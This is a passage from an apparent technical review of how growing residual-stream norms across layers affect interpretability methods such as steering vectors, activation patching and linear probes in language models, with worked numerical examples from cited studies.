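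The gap in norm between the two kinds of response also widened with depth, but norm growth alone could cause this. A gap that stays at 10 percent of the norm widens from 5 to 20 as the norm grows from 50 to 200. A better measure would be the reasoning-specific part as a fraction of the common part, which is 117/186 = 0.63 in the last quarter. Plotting this fraction for every layer would show whether reasoning takes up more of the stream towards the end.

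One of the paper's measures, the cosine between the common and the reasoning-specific parts, doesn't depend on scale. It fell from 0.31 at layer 5 to about 0.06 in late layers, so the two parts do become more distinct in direction, and norm growth can't explain this.

The meaning of the late features is less certain. In Qwen3-8B, the words with the highest activation at layer 20 were mostly mathematical terms such as "polynomial", while at layer 30 they were connectives such as "but", "so" and "thus". Late layers play a large part in choosing the next word, and these connectives are much more common in reasoned text, so some of the late reasoning features may reflect the style of the output. Comparing the same words in responses with and without reasoning would help separate style from reasoning.

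Zhang and colleagues also multiplied unusually long stream vectors by 0.1 in the last quarter of layers, and compared the damage with that from shrinking the vectors of random tokens. In Qwen3-14B, with 1 percent of tokens affected per layer, shrinking the long vectors reduced accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 58.8 to 11.4 percent, while shrinking random ones reduced it to 46.8 percent.

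The word "suppression" overstates this intervention's effect on the next sublayer and understates its effect on the ones after it. Normalization cancels the factor of 0.1, so the next sublayer reads the same input and writes the same vector, which is now ten times as large relative to the stream. A perpendicular write with a relative update size of 0.3 would normally turn the stream by 17 degrees, but it turns the shrunken stream by 72. The damage therefore comes from new writes overwhelming old content. Since the random tokens received the same treatment, the experiment is still evidence that tokens with long streams matter more than others at the same layer. It doesn't show that the model depends on the length of those streams, or that reasoning causes the norm to grow with depth.

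### Steering with a fixed coefficient

Researchers add a steering vector to the stream during inference to change the model's behaviour. They typically compute it as the average difference between activations on two contrasting sets of text, multiply it by a coefficient, and add it at one layer. A vector of norm 10 at right angles to the stream turns a stream of norm 50 by 11.3 degrees and one of norm 187 by 3.1 degrees. If researchers use the same vector length at an earlier and a later layer and find a weaker effect at the later one, the cause may be that the vector is smaller relative to the stream there.

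The differences between models are even larger than those between layers. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) set its range of coefficients from the average norm at the steered layer. The table also gives each range relative to the stream's norm, and the angle by which adding a perpendicular vector of norm 10 would rotate the stream.

| Model family | Average norm | Largest coefficient | Share of the norm | Turn from a vector of norm 10 |
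|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1,577 | 1,000 | 63% | 0.4° |
| Gemma | 772 | 400 | 52% | 0.7° |
| Llama | 35 | 10 | 29% | 16° |

Even with this adjustment, the steering in Qwen was stronger than intended. The average norm covered all prompt tokens, including the chat template, but the generated tokens had a norm of only about 840. A coefficient of 1,000 was therefore 119 percent of the norm at these tokens, enough to turn the stream by 50 degrees instead of 32. The first tokens of the template may have raised the prompt average, since they often have extreme norms. Measuring the norm at the tokens that will be steered is safer.

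### Choosing the unit of dose

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids such errors by scaling the steering vector separately for each token. A coefficient from 0 to 1 sets the added vector's length as a fraction of that token's norm, so a vector perpendicular to the stream turns every token's stream by the same angle. The added vector is therefore no longer constant, since it is longer for tokens with larger norms.

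Most other designs use one steering vector length per layer. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets the length to a fraction of the stream's norm at the layer, mainly to make models of different sizes comparable. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) multiplies the average norm of one of its two contrasting sets by a weak, intermediate or strong coefficient. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) gives each vector the norm of the layer's mean activation. Averaging cancels out differences between tokens, so this length also depends on how similar the tokens' activations are at that layer.

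Another approach bases the unit of steering strength on the feature itself. *CorrSteer* (2025) sets each coefficient to the feature's average value in samples where the model succeeded at the task. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a model that reads both images and text, explains why it didn't use the stream's full norm as its unit. At layers 22 to 24, the stream's average norm was 244 to 391, while the differences between emotional and neutral examples had norms of only 33 to 59. A steering vector as long as the stream would have been about seven times as long as these differences, and the researchers expected it to produce degenerate text.

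This objection applies to a coefficient of 1 but not to relative doses in general, since a coefficient of about 0.14 would give the vector its natural length in that model. A fraction of the norm measures how far the vector turns the stream, while a multiple of the natural contrast measures how far it pushes the stream beyond what the model normally produces. The two units give different comparisons between layers if a feature makes up 14 percent of the stream at one layer and 3 percent at another.

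When a method steers at several layers, its strength at each layer can depend on the number of features chosen there as well as on the norm of the residual stream. *CircuitSteer* (2026) adds a vector at each of several layers, all scaled by the same coefficient. Each vector is the average of the decoder vectors of the chosen features at that layer. Averaging is meant to make the steering strength independent of the number of features, but the average of four perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length 0.5, and the average of sixteen has length 0.25.

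### Steering at equal doses

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) directly tests how depth affects steering at a fixed relative dose. Raj steered four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards or away from seven behaviours, such as flattering the user or refusing requests. The dose, η, is the norm of the added vector divided by the average norm of the residual stream at the layer where it is added.

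In one experiment, Raj set η to 0.20 at seven depths, from a quarter to three quarters of the way through each model. A perpendicular vector of this size turns a stream of average norm by 11.3 degrees at every depth. He steered one behaviour and measured how much the model's preference for each of the other six changed. The average change in probability was about 0.036 at 42 percent of the depth, but only 0.006 to 0.016 at the other six depths. Depth therefore affects the result even when the relative dose is fixed.

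This experiment measures side effects on other behaviours, so the best depth for changing the intended behaviour could be different. The average over four models may also hide differences between them. In Raj's search for the best layer for each behaviour, the best layers were at 35 to 52 percent of the depth in the two Llama models and Mistral, and at 63 to 70 percent in Qwen2.5.

That search did not use equal doses across layers. Within each layer, Raj scaled the vectors for all seven behaviours to the average of their original norms, then tried the same coefficients at every layer. The relative dose therefore depended on how large the contrasts between behaviours were compared with the stream, and a layer could have come out best because its contrasts were unusually large. Repeating the search for each intended behaviour at a fixed η would remove this ambiguity.

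Relative dose, η, also predicted damage well. In 56 steered conditions, the loss on ordinary text rose with η, with a rank correlation of 0.82 overall and between 0.56 and 0.91 within each model. Raj doesn't report the same correlation for the raw coefficients, so it's unclear whether η is the better predictor. The size of the vector doesn't explain the change in behaviour, because random vectors of the same norm moved the intended behaviour by 0.001 on average, compared with 0.124 for the learned ones.

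Two vectors added at different layers with the same relative dose end up as different shares of the later stream, as do the writes of early and late heads. At GPT-2 XL's norms, a relative dose of 20 percent is a vector of norm 10 at layer 5 and of norm 37 at layer 35. If later layers don't change them, the two vectors make up 4 and 15 percent of the stream at layer 41. Vectors with the same absolute length end up as the same share of the final stream but turn the stream by different angles where they are added. A study of steering by depth should therefore report both the relative dose and the absolute length.

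The effect of a steering vector also depends on its direction relative to the stream. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that stores stream vectors with large norms from earlier in the same response. When the method detects a peak in the norm, it adds a multiple of the stored vector closest in direction to the current stream. They describe this as amplifying the reasoning, and it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 60 to 67 percent. But normalization removes most of the added vector's effect. If the added vector is a tenth as long as the stream and has a cosine of 0.9 with it, it lengthens the stream by 9 percent and turns it by about 2 degrees. Any benefit must come from that small turn or from later layers' writes being smaller relative to the lengthened stream.

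### Patching between tokens and layers

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with an activation from another run, to see what changes. If researchers replace the whole stream at one token and layer, the next sublayer receives the same input at that token as in the other run, regardless of the norm. But if the new stream has a larger norm than the original, later sublayers' outputs change its direction less, and its content lasts longer.

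This effect is strongest when the patch moves a vector to a different layer. Patchscopes, for example, inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt and has the model explain it in words. Suppose someone takes a stream of norm 187 from a late layer and inserts it at an early layer, where the norm is usually 50. The following layers write vectors suited to a stream of norm 50, so a typical write of norm 10 turns the inserted stream by 3 degrees instead of 11. The model may then fail to process content that it could have processed at the usual norm. Rescaling the vector to the norm of the stream it replaces avoids this problem and leaves the vector's direction unchanged.

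When a feature component of length 10 is patched from a stream of norm 50 into one of norm 187, its normalized size falls to about a quarter of the original. One must then choose whether to multiply it by 3.7, which preserves its size in the next sublayer's normalized input, or leave its length unchanged, which preserves its direct contribution to the final logits if the final norms of the two runs are similar.

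### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that computes w·x + b from the stream x and predicts that a property is present if the result is positive. The product w·x scales with the norm of x, but b is constant, so a probe trained at one layer may fail at another. Suppose a probe trained where the norm is 50 predicts the property when the component of x along w is longer than 5. A component that is 8 percent of the norm has length 4 at that layer, which is below the threshold. At a layer where the norm is 187, the same 8 percent has length 15, so the probe predicts that the property is present.

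Training a separate probe for each layer doesn't completely solve the problem. Many probes penalize the squared size of their weights to prevent overfitting. If the stream's norm is 3.7 times as large, the weights can be 3.7 times smaller for the same output, and the penalty falls by a factor of about 14. Late probes can then fit their training data more closely, so a difference in accuracy between layers could partly reflect the weaker penalty.

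Dividing each layer's activations by one constant before training, as *Gemma Scope* does for its autoencoders, puts all the probes on the same scale. Dividing by each token's norm would also do this, but it would remove any information in the norm itself. A probe can use that information as a shortcut. For example, a probe trained to tell reasoned from direct responses in Qwen3 could succeed partly because their residual streams have different norms, a difference that later sublayers can't read directly. Comparing the probe's accuracy with and without per-token normalization would show how much it relies on the norm.
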